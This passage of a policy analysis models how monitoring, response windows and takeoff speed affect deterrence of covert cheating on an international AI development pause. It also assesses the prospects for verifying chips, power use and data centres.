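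Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change as governments grasp what is at stake. A signed agreement would probably help, because the violator would have broken a promise and its rivals could defend an attack as enforcement. The Krasnoyarsk and North Korean violations give some reason to doubt that states will act as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, although neither violation threatened to give one country power over all the others.

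Attackers also need to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as a clear trigger. The researcher David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months or years. MIRI considers this the latest possible trigger and would respond to earlier steps, such as making advanced chips or concentrating many of them in one place.

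Triggering the penalty earlier makes it more robust to a fast takeoff. Under the draft agreement, a state would already be in violation once an unmonitored site exceeded the 16-chip limit. Rivals who found the site at that point could still punish the state, even if a fast takeoff was coming, because it would not yet have the power that takeoff would bring. But they would have to detect much fainter evidence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing rivals' progress reliably is harder than supporters of sabotage admit. Acting on faint evidence also makes rivals more likely to attack an innocent state.

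Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) would also rely on resilience, rather than threats of attack, to deter conflict over AI. A country that can withstand an attack has less reason to panic about a rival's progress. But if resilience means protecting data centres against sabotage, it also protects a violator's. In the example, if sabotage removed only 50% of the gain from cheating instead of 80%, the penalty needed at 90% detection would rise from 17 to 33.

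## What if fast takeoff also leaves less time to respond?

The earlier calculations used the same probability of detection for every takeoff speed, but a fast takeoff would probably leave rivals less time to act on a finding. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models how time affects deterrence as a game between two countries, a leader and a follower. They agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research, but each could secretly keep improving it. The model shows how much monitoring would deter both countries from cheating and whether both would be willing to pay for it.

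### Four payoffs

The game can end in cooperation, where both countries pause, or in a race, where both advance. It can also end in a breakout, where one country advances in secret while the other is left waiting and does not respond in time.

In Gan's baseline, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the value of control. Developing AI subtracts a total of 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, removes the payoffs from survival and control but leaves these deductions in place. Gan uses p for the probability of catastrophe, but p already stands for detection here, so we write it as r₀ (10% in the baseline) if neither country advances, r₁ (20%) if one does and r₂ (40%) if both do.

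| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | (1 − r₀) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout | (1 − r₁) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race | (1 − r₂) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | (1 − r₁) × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The same payoffs can be used in an inspection game. A successful breakout brings 3.2 instead of 2.5, so the gain d is 0.7. A country caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of 2.5, so the penalty b is 1.5. The deterrence threshold d/(b + d) is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

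In this game, the other country responds to a violation by restarting its own AI development, without intending to punish the violator. Iklé's complaint about merely restoring the balance does not apply here, because the resulting race is more dangerous and more expensive than the agreement.

The threat to restart is also credible. Once a country has learned that its rival is cheating, restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. A country restarts if the control it expects to recover, allowing for the risk of catastrophe, outweighs the extra development cost and the extra danger to its survival. In the baseline, the expected gain is 1.2 and the added cost and danger total 0.8. Restarting is therefore in the country's own interest, whereas sanctions and sabotage require governments to accept a loss in order to hurt somebody else.

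However, the model assumes that restarting wipes out the cheat's head start and leaves each country with half the control. By the same formula, if the head start reduced the other country's share to less than a third, that country would do better to wait than to restart, and the cheat would lose nothing by being discovered.

### The monitoring that deters and the monitoring that states will pay for

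With Gan's payoffs, the earlier condition for continuous monitoring, mw > ln(1 + d/b), becomes

mw > ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

If the window is 12 months, monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

At this rate, neither country would gain by attempting a breakout, even though 68% of attempts would succeed before inspectors caught them. A government might still want more assurance, and to reduce that share to 10%, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

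The two countries might refuse that much monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monitoring rate, and a country joins only if cooperation still leaves it at least as well off as a race. Before this reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. In the baseline, that is enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, but less than a third of what it would take to stop nine breakouts in ten.

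An agreement can hold whenever the inspection rate needed for deterrence is below the rate both countries will pay for. Gan does not prove that it will, because racing remains an equilibrium even after both sign.

### Why time runs out during a pause

In the baseline, the follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

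Gan uses the catch-up time as the response window. A leader that finds the violation and restarts within it is still ahead.

During a pause that both countries respect, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips to cheat with and takes less time to catch up.

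| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring that would deter them. They start to prefer racing in month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost more than either country would accept. If the leader needs one month to restart, the countries prefer racing from month 14.8, and if it needs two, from month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

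In Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as the baseline agreement.

The date when cooperation ends depends strongly on how fast computing power grows. If it doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends in month 10.9. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, total installed computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, and cooperation would end later than in Gan's baseline.

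The model may also overstate what a follower gains from a breakout. In the baseline, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader if nobody responded. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be worth cheating for only if the follower could use it immediately.

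### Near-equal rivals and faster takeoffs

A follower that relies on its own research closes the gap more quickly because it has no source of progress that fades. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. The two countries would not pay for that much monitoring unless it became cheaper. If the cost of monitoring halved, an agreement could begin.

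How long cooperation lasts also depends on how the leader and follower divide control. If the leader would get 55% of the control whether they race or keep the agreement, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. If the leader would get 45%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7.

Between countries with the same capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. Gan therefore measures the window by the time the cheat needs to build a decisive lead. Suppose this takes N months of full-speed work at the start of the pause. After t months of pause, the same work takes w months, where

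(2^(w/12) − 1) × 2^(t/12) = 2^(N/12) − 1

The factor 2^(t/12) is the growth in research capacity since the pause began. If N is 12, the window after a year is 7.0 months, and cooperation ends in month 12.4. If six months of work is enough for a decisive lead, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost, because the window is too short from the first day. If we adjust the formula for computing power that doubles every nine months, as in Epoch AI's figures, and keep N at 12, an agreement lasts until about month 17.

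Gan's baseline assumes an 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When Gan doubled this to 36 months, the last date for cooperation moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. This does not show that takeoff speed is unimportant, because Gan kept the follower six months behind and its initial catch-up time at 12 months, which fixed the window that a faster or slower takeoff might change.

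The formula for equal rivals can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose a breakout becomes decisive only when it completes the takeoff, so that N is the length of the takeoff. Cooperation then lasts until month 22.8 with an 18-month takeoff and until month 5.7 with a 9-month takeoff. With a 6-month takeoff, it cannot begin. Gan reports that the median forecasts published with the AI Futures Project's model range from 9 to 18 months for this period, so forecasters who broadly agree that takeoff will be quick could still disagree about whether an agreement would last half a year or almost two years.

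### How dangerous the race is

The baseline gives a race a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of takeoff, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and an unrestrained takeoff by the leader alone has a 75% chance. If r₂ is 80%, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is less than the value of waiting as long as waiting leaves any chance of survival. The leader would therefore not restart after discovering a violation, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower.

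Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but at the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation ends again in month 10.4. If an agreement is signed when a race looks nearly suicidal, neither monitoring nor the threat of a race would protect it at first.

A mild danger causes the opposite problem. If an unrestrained takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race between the two countries has a 28% chance. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

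Countries can make an agreement last longer by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and verifying that promise too. In the simulation, the promise cuts the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, because the follower otherwise does less safety research than the leader. Applying the same cut to r₀ raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes a breakout less tempting and gives both countries a reason to spend more on monitoring, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

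Agreements can also collapse for reasons other than cheating, and expecting this can make a collapse more likely. Gan's payoff for cooperation leaves this risk out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, which at a steady rate is about 19% over a 36-month pause. If a collapse means a race, cooperation in Gan's game is worth about 2.2 instead of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 45%. The countries would also be willing to fund less monitoring, and at the baseline cost the agreement could not begin.

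### When the penalty grows with the prize

With a fixed penalty, the threshold approaches 100% as the gain from cheating grows. Gan's formulas give a different result. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, raises the value of strategic control from 4 to 40 and then to 400 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Value of control | Gain from a breakout | Penalty if caught | Threshold | Threshold if the penalty stayed at 1.5 |
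|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% | 32% |
| 40 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 66% | 90% |
| 400 | 139.3 | 60.9 | 70% | 99% |

The threshold never exceeds 70%, however large the prize becomes. A country that complies expects half of the control, and a race puts that half at greater risk by raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40%. A country caught cheating therefore loses more as the prize grows. Each extra unit of control adds 0.35 to the gain from cheating and 0.15 to the penalty for being caught, which limits the threshold to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15), or 70%.

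A larger prize even makes the agreement last longer in this model. With control worth 40, each country would pay for up to 0.26 findings a month, and the agreement would need a window of only 4.2 months. The baseline window is still 5.7 months after two years.

The result depends on how dangerous the race is. If r₂ were 20% instead of 40%, a race would put less of the prize at risk, and the limit would rise from 70% to 87.5%. A government that thinks a race is no more dangerous than a pause faces a penalty that hardly grows with the prize, so its threshold again approaches 100%.

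The 70% limit also depends on the cheat losing its head start. Suppose that control is worth 40 and a caught cheat would still win three quarters of it in the race that follows. The race is then worth 17.8 to the cheat and cooperation is worth 18.7, so the penalty is only 0.9 and the threshold is 94%. The threshold would approach 100% with a still larger prize. A few months of secret work could easily leave a lasting head start in a fast takeoff, so the 70% limit is probably too optimistic for the case where it would matter most.

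Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, describe a similar game in which a larger prize does undermine the agreement. Cooperation is worth 1, and a detected violation leads to a race. Cooperation is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, an agreement is stable as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Inspectors help by finding the violation early, which keeps that chance close to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. If winning is worth more than about 2.2, a country would prefer an evenly matched race to the agreement, so it would cheat even if it knew inspectors would catch it at once. Aarne and Petrie concede that their model treats losing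 a race as exactly as bad as a catastrophe, and that a more realistic value for losing could make cheating more tempting.

The two games differ in what a complying country keeps. In Aarne and Petrie's game, the value of the agreement stays at 1 however much winning is worth, whereas in Gan's, each country keeps half the prize while it waits. Gan's assumption is plausible for a pause after which both countries resume development, if each trusts the other to share or compete fairly later. It is much less plausible for a permanent ban, because a complying country would never receive any benefits superintelligence might bring.

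### A large gain and a short window together

Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control, so the dates illustrate how the model works and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. The model also uses a single number for the payoff from a breakout. For a risk-neutral government that does not know how takeoff will go, that number can be the average gain if the time to respond is the same in every case, but not if the largest gains come with the least time to respond.

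The running example can show how much a shorter response window matters. It has a penalty of 10, a 10% chance of fast takeoff, and a gain from cheating of 5 if takeoff is slow and 500 if it is fast. Suppose the response window is 24 months in a slow takeoff and 3 months in a fast one; these numbers are also invented. The inspector cannot tell in advance whether takeoff will be fast, so the monitoring rate is the same in both cases.

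A violation escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), and escaping is worth b plus the gain. With S and F again standing for the slow and fast gains, the state complies if

(1 − q)(b + S)e^(−m × slow window) + q(b + F)e^(−m × fast window) < b

With the numbers filled in, this becomes

13.5e^(−24m) + 51e^(−3m) < 10

The monitoring rate must be above 0.54 findings a month. If both windows were 24 months, a rate of 0.078 would be enough, so the short window in the fast scenario raises the required rate about sevenfold.

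At 0.54 findings a month, the first term is about 0.00003. An inspector who finds something about every two months is almost certain to catch a violation within two years, so the slow scenario offers almost no incentive to cheat. The second term starts nearly four times as large and shrinks an eighth as fast, so it accounts for nearly all of the remaining incentive. The required rate is therefore very close to ln(5.1)/3, the rate we get if we ignore the slow scenario's gain.

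Changing the gain and the window one at a time shows that they reinforce each other.

| Gain in a fast takeoff | Window in a fast takeoff | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 0.017 |
| 5 | 3 months | 0.019 |
| 500 | 24 months | 0.078 |
| 500 | 3 months | 0.54 |

A short window alone raises the required rate by about an eighth, because a state that could gain only 5 is not much tempted by a 10% chance of escaping more easily. A large gain alone multiplies the rate by 4.6, and the two together multiply it by 32.

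The short window matters much less if fast takeoff is very unlikely. With a 1% chance of fast takeoff, 0.041 findings a month is enough to make the state comply, compared with 0.029 if both windows were 24 months. Once the chance passes about 2%, the prospect of a fast takeoff outweighs the penalty even if the state is sure to be caught in a slow one, so the inspector has to be able to catch the state within three months. If the state raises its estimate to 47% after seeing AI systems take over most AI research, the required rate rises to 1.06 findings a month.

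An inspectorate could miss this if it looked only at its average detection rate. At 0.10 findings a month, it would catch about 91% of violations in a slow takeoff and 26% in a fast one. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, the average is 84.5%, which would be just enough to deter cheating if detection were equally likely in both. But the state would still expect to gain about 29 by cheating, because inspectors would be most likely to miss a violation in a fast takeoff, when it was worth most. Deterrence requires 0.54 findings a month, at which the inspectorate would catch 98% of violations on average but only 80% in a fast takeoff.

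A penalty that grows with the prize would help here as well. If a caught cheat in a fast takeoff loses 214 instead of 10, which sets the threshold at 70% when the gain is 500, the required rate falls from 0.54 to 0.28 findings a month. That is still nearly seven times the rate required if both windows were 24 months, so a larger penalty does not remove the problem of having less time to respond.

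### Can an agreement lengthen the window?

In the running example, the required monitoring rate is almost inversely proportional to the length of the fast window. The rate falls from 0.54 with a 3-month window to 0.27 with a 6-month window and 0.14 with a 12-month window. Negotiators might therefore gain as much by lengthening the window as by paying for more inspectors.

*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes setting the limits of a pause so that there is enough time to respond to a violation. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. An AI agreement could similarly cap capabilities at a level from which a well-equipped team would need two to three years to reach dangerous AI. Because estimates are so uncertain, this target is meant to ensure that the true figure is at least one year. Better AI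 speeds up further research, so even a harmless model may leave too little time to catch someone who builds on it.

A lower limit on chips can make up for a higher limit on capability, and vice versa. The target would still be hard to reach now. *AI breakout time* estimates that at current rates AI is one to two years from fully automating its own improvement, and recommends destroying some existing models, including GPT-6.

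The limits would also have to become stricter over time. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, Gan's formula for equal rivals implies that a breakout time of two years would fall below one year after about 19 months, even if nobody's AI improved. The forum post proposes adjusting the limits, for instance by withdrawing a permitted model if someone leaks a more efficient training method.

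Slowing the spread of ideas would help against a follower that depends on them. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of its research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3 months, although the window would also shrink more slowly later.

Plan A would make AI development more open by publishing almost all training code and algorithms, but ideas would also spread more. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could then use 38% of the progress made under the agreement, compared with 7% if governments guarded algorithms strictly. Openness might help inspectors notice violations, but in Gan's model it would have to raise the monitoring rate enough to make up for the shorter window.

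Plan A would also allow countries to build more computing power, since companies could use it for safety research and for safer but less efficient methods. The AI Futures Project recognises that unused computing power would make takeoff very fast if the agreement collapsed. It proposes putting each side's new data centres where the other could easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and having the owners destroy them if the agreement ends. Each side would then rely on a smaller reserve of chips agreed in advance.

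This would slow a race between two countries that had both complied. But it could weaken the response to a covert project, because the other country would have to restart with only its reserve while the cheating country still had its hidden chips. The reserve would need to be large enough to outpace any project inspectors might have missed.

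## Could AI verification reach the detection probabilities these models require?

In the running example, inspectors must catch 33.3% of violations to deter a state that is sure of slow takeoff, 84.5% to deter one that gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, and 98.0% to deter one that is sure of fast takeoff. Nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch covert AI work under an agreement, because no such agreement exists. Researchers have instead estimated how many chips a state could hide, tested methods of detection, and looked at how often authorities discover similar offences.

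### How many chips could a state hide?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would begin with a count of the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that this might work because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and most of the rest can be traced through sales records. The group behind the plan expects to trace about 98.5% of all chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report a similar figure from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan: about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

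*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a less reassuring estimate. Of the 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but that still leaves about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for.

None of these percentages is a detection probability. A covert project would use only untraced chips, so tracing 98.5% of chips limits the project's size but does not give inspectors a 98.5% chance of finding it.

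In a supplement on covert projects, Plan A estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently, China would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Plan A gives an 80% chance that the true figure falls in that range.

American export controls offer a partial check on this estimate, since smugglers have been evading them for years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If all of those chips reached China, the remaining 360,000 or so in the median estimate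 came to about 1.6% of the world total, slightly above the top of Plan A's range. The smugglers had an easier task, however, because export controls do not include a worldwide chip count or foreign inspectors.

For its estimate, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. It based this range partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. A 25% chance of detection deters cheating only if the gain is less than a third of the penalty, so it would not deter even the state that is sure of slow takeoff.

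But a large covert project would need many shipments, and investigators might need to find only one. If a project relies on ten shipments and each has an independent 25% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 94%. Epoch AI also notes that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. Such discoveries often come late, though. If investigators learn in 2028 about chips that disappeared in 2025, the detection may come too late to count towards p.

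### Is a 10% chance of success too low to tempt a state?

In one branch of Plan A's scenario, China attempts a covert project, which must stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that it does both at less than 10% and concludes that the strategy "would not be worth taking".

Someone commenting on the team's behalf under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gave three reasons for the low estimate: the project would struggle to stay hidden, monitoring would make it hard to use the best legal AI systems for secret research, and the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, a state that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

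A low chance of success does not by itself make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that 10% of attempts succeed, 70% end in detection and punishment, and the remaining 20% fail without anyone noticing. If an unnoticed failure costs the state nothing, then

expected payoff from cheating = 0.1 × gain − 0.7 × penalty

A state expects to lose by cheating only if the gain is less than seven times the penalty. In the running example, a fast takeoff brings a gain of 500 and the penalty is 10, so the state expects to come out 43 ahead by cheating. Deterring it would require a chance of success below 1.4% or a penalty above 71.

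The 20% of attempts that fail unnoticed also matter, because a project that is too slow brings no penalty. A success rate below 10% is therefore compatible with weak detection. If 30% of attempts were punished, 60% were too slow and 10% succeeded, cheating would be worthwhile whenever the gain from success was more than three times the penalty.

Plan A's conclusion could still be right if the response to a discovery were severe enough. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter estimated a chance of over 70% that spies would uncover a covert project, and expected the project's rivals to bomb it. The commenter was assuming a stricter agreement, under which governments had already dismantled the industry that makes advanced chips. Governments willing to do that would probably also be willing to impose a penalty well above 71.

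The gain might also be smaller under Plan A. Someone replying in the same discussion argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage while everyone else kept advancing, but might matter a great deal after a complete shutdown. The original commenter thought the gain would be larger under Plan A, because a secret superintelligence could use the world's many data centres, robots and drones.

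A state might have reason to cheat even if it did not expect its project to win under the agreement. If the deal broke down, hidden chips would give it a head start in the race that followed, and the team's comment estimates about a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or seriously degrade before 2040. Suppose the deal collapses in half of the cases where a slow project has gone unnoticed, and the head start is worth 50. That adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 to the expected payoff, which offsets most of the expected penalty of 7.

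A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. China would also get this benefit by complying, so it is not part of d, which compares cheating with complying. But the benefit could attract a state that never intended to comply and would otherwise race openly. Suppose slowing its rival is worth 8 to such a state, even if inspectors eventually catch it. A 70% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 7, so signing in order to cheat is worth 1 more than racing, even if the covert project has no chance of success. Early detection would reduce this benefit, so it is useful even against projects that are too slow to win.

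### Searching for hidden sites

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether data from the American power grid could reveal undeclared chips through their electricity use. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow outside monitored sites, use about as much electricity as 20 households once cooling is included, and they use it day and night. Parshall concludes that analysts could almost always identify a group of this size if it had its own meter.

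Utilities have already found hidden users of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Grid data alone would not reveal chips that drew their power through a larger customer. Inspectors would have to visit possible sites, and Parshall calculates how many visits would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. In many scenarios the number is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the US government carries out each year.

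Inspectors can visit a small share of a country's millions of commercial buildings and still be likely to detect a project spread over many of them, because they need to find only one site. If they visit a random 3% of possible sites, a project at a single site has a 97% chance of escaping them. A project spread over 100 sites escapes only if they miss all 100, which has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 98% takes only about 30% more visits. A project at a single site would be much easier to see. Parshall estimates that a site able to train a very large model within two years would use as much electricity as 26,000 homes, enough for satellites to find it.

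Parshall's two-year target is a problem if takeoff is fast. A steady programme of visits with a 95% chance of finding a project within 24 months has only about a 31% chance of finding it within 3 months. Deterrence required a detection rate of 0.54 per month when the response window was 3 months in a fast takeoff and 24 months in a slow one. Parshall's target corresponds to about 0.12 per month, so inspectors would need more than four times as many visits, or about 130,000 a year if the original number was 30,000.

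The study also concerns private groups in the United States, where the government would help with the search. A state running its own covert project could withhold its utilities' data, restrict visits and generate power off the grid. Parshall leaves this possibility for later work. Some of the methods in *How to Catch a GPU* depend on utilities' cooperation or access to a country's airspace. Even a facility with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though difficult to conceal, could not be ruled out with full confidence.

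Inspectors who already have access to a data centre can do better. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the most successful evasion method went undetected about one time in seven after a day, but training an equally good model that way took 93% more computing power.

### Six layers of verification

An agreement could combine several verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

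| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain unsolved, and some suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Use measurements such as power consumption to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the analysis probably needs a separate trusted computing cluster |
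| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through spies, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure) and the layers are independent. The probability that a violation escapes all six is then 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The overall chance of detection is 98.4%, just enough to deter the state that is sure of fast takeoff.

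The 98.4% detection probability depends largely on assuming that the six layers fail independently. If there is also a 10% chance that something defeats all six at once, detection falls to 0.9 × 98.4%, or 88.6%.

| Chance that all six layers fail together | Overall detection probability | Gain divided by penalty at which cheating starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 63 |
| 1% | 97.5% | 38 |
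| 5% | 93.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 88.6% | 7.8 |
| 20% | 78.8% | 3.7 |

At a detection probability of 88.6%, the state in the running example complies as long as it gives fast takeoff a probability below about 15%. Adding six more layers of the same quality would raise detection only to 90.0%, because they would share the same weakness. Keeping the original six layers and halving the chance of a shared failure would raise detection to 93.5%. To deter a state that is sure of fast takeoff, those six layers would need a chance of shared failure below about 0.4%. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a system that has never been tested against a state determined to evade it.

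In practice, several layers are quite likely to fail together. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and some intelligence work all depend on someone inside the project revealing it, so a small and loyal staff could defeat several layers at once. The three technical layers mainly monitor chips that inspectors know about. They could help against undeclared chips if the hardware were designed not to work outside the agreed rules, but older chips without this protection might have to be replaced first.

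According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but the other three layers need relatively little preparation. If each of those three had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, their combined detection probability would be 87.5%. A 10% chance of a shared failure would lower it to 78.8%, which would no longer deter a state that gives fast takeoff a 10% chance.

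According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential analysis. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost under ten billion dollars and that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But they also report Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so an agreement might have to begin before the technical layers of verification were ready.

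### Findings that a state can explain away

A detection probability in an inspection game assumes that everyone recognises a violation when inspectors find one. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains why they may not. A failed technical check could result from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software, and inspectors cannot tell which from the result. The risk of detection deters a cheat less if it expects its rivals to accept an excuse. But if inspectors treat every error as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

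Governments could wait for more evidence before they respond, but this lowers the chance that a cheating state will face any response. Suppose that 2% of states are cheating, and that a check raises an alarm for 90% of cheating states and 5% of innocent ones. Suppose also that governments repeat the check and respond only if every check raises an alarm.

| Alarms required | Chance that the accused state is cheating | Share of cheating states that face a response |
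|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 90% |
| 2 | 87% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% |

After one alarm, the accused state is probably innocent, whereas after three it is almost certainly guilty. But requiring three alarms misses more than a quarter of cheating states, so the 84.5% threshold is out of reach. Repeated checks also take time, and if each took a month, three would use up the whole response window in the fast takeoff example. The table also assumes that errors are independent. If the same software fault causes all three alarms, the second and third provide no further evidence of cheating.

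Plan A estimates that China could divert up to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The amount China could safely divert would be smaller if the United States would respond to weaker evidence. If the United States would wait for proof, China could ignore suspicion as long as it left no proof.

Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access, and a fast procedure for challenging a state. A single alarm would then lead to a closer look instead of a punishment, as in Avenhaus's model of repeated inspections.

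### Who decides how much detection is enough?

Better technology can raise the probability of detection, but Daley argues that deciding what probability to accept is a political judgment. In the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. No technical expert had derived either number; each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

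Daley uses Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how such disputes go. A tester could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured a cheater and said that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult muffling a test would be. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science. Daley expects similar arguments about what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon.

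Inspection games support this view up to a point. The threshold d/(b + d) depends on what a rival government wants and fears, and sensors can't measure that. Two governments could agree that monitoring catches 90% of violations and still disagree about whether that is adequate, because one thinks its rival puts the chance of fast takeoff at 5% and the other thinks its rival puts it at 30%. In the running example, the first would be right to sign and the second would be right to refuse. But the model does limit what each can reasonably claim. A government that demands 99.9% detection must believe that its rival's gain is about a thousand times the penalty, and other governments can ask it to justify that belief.

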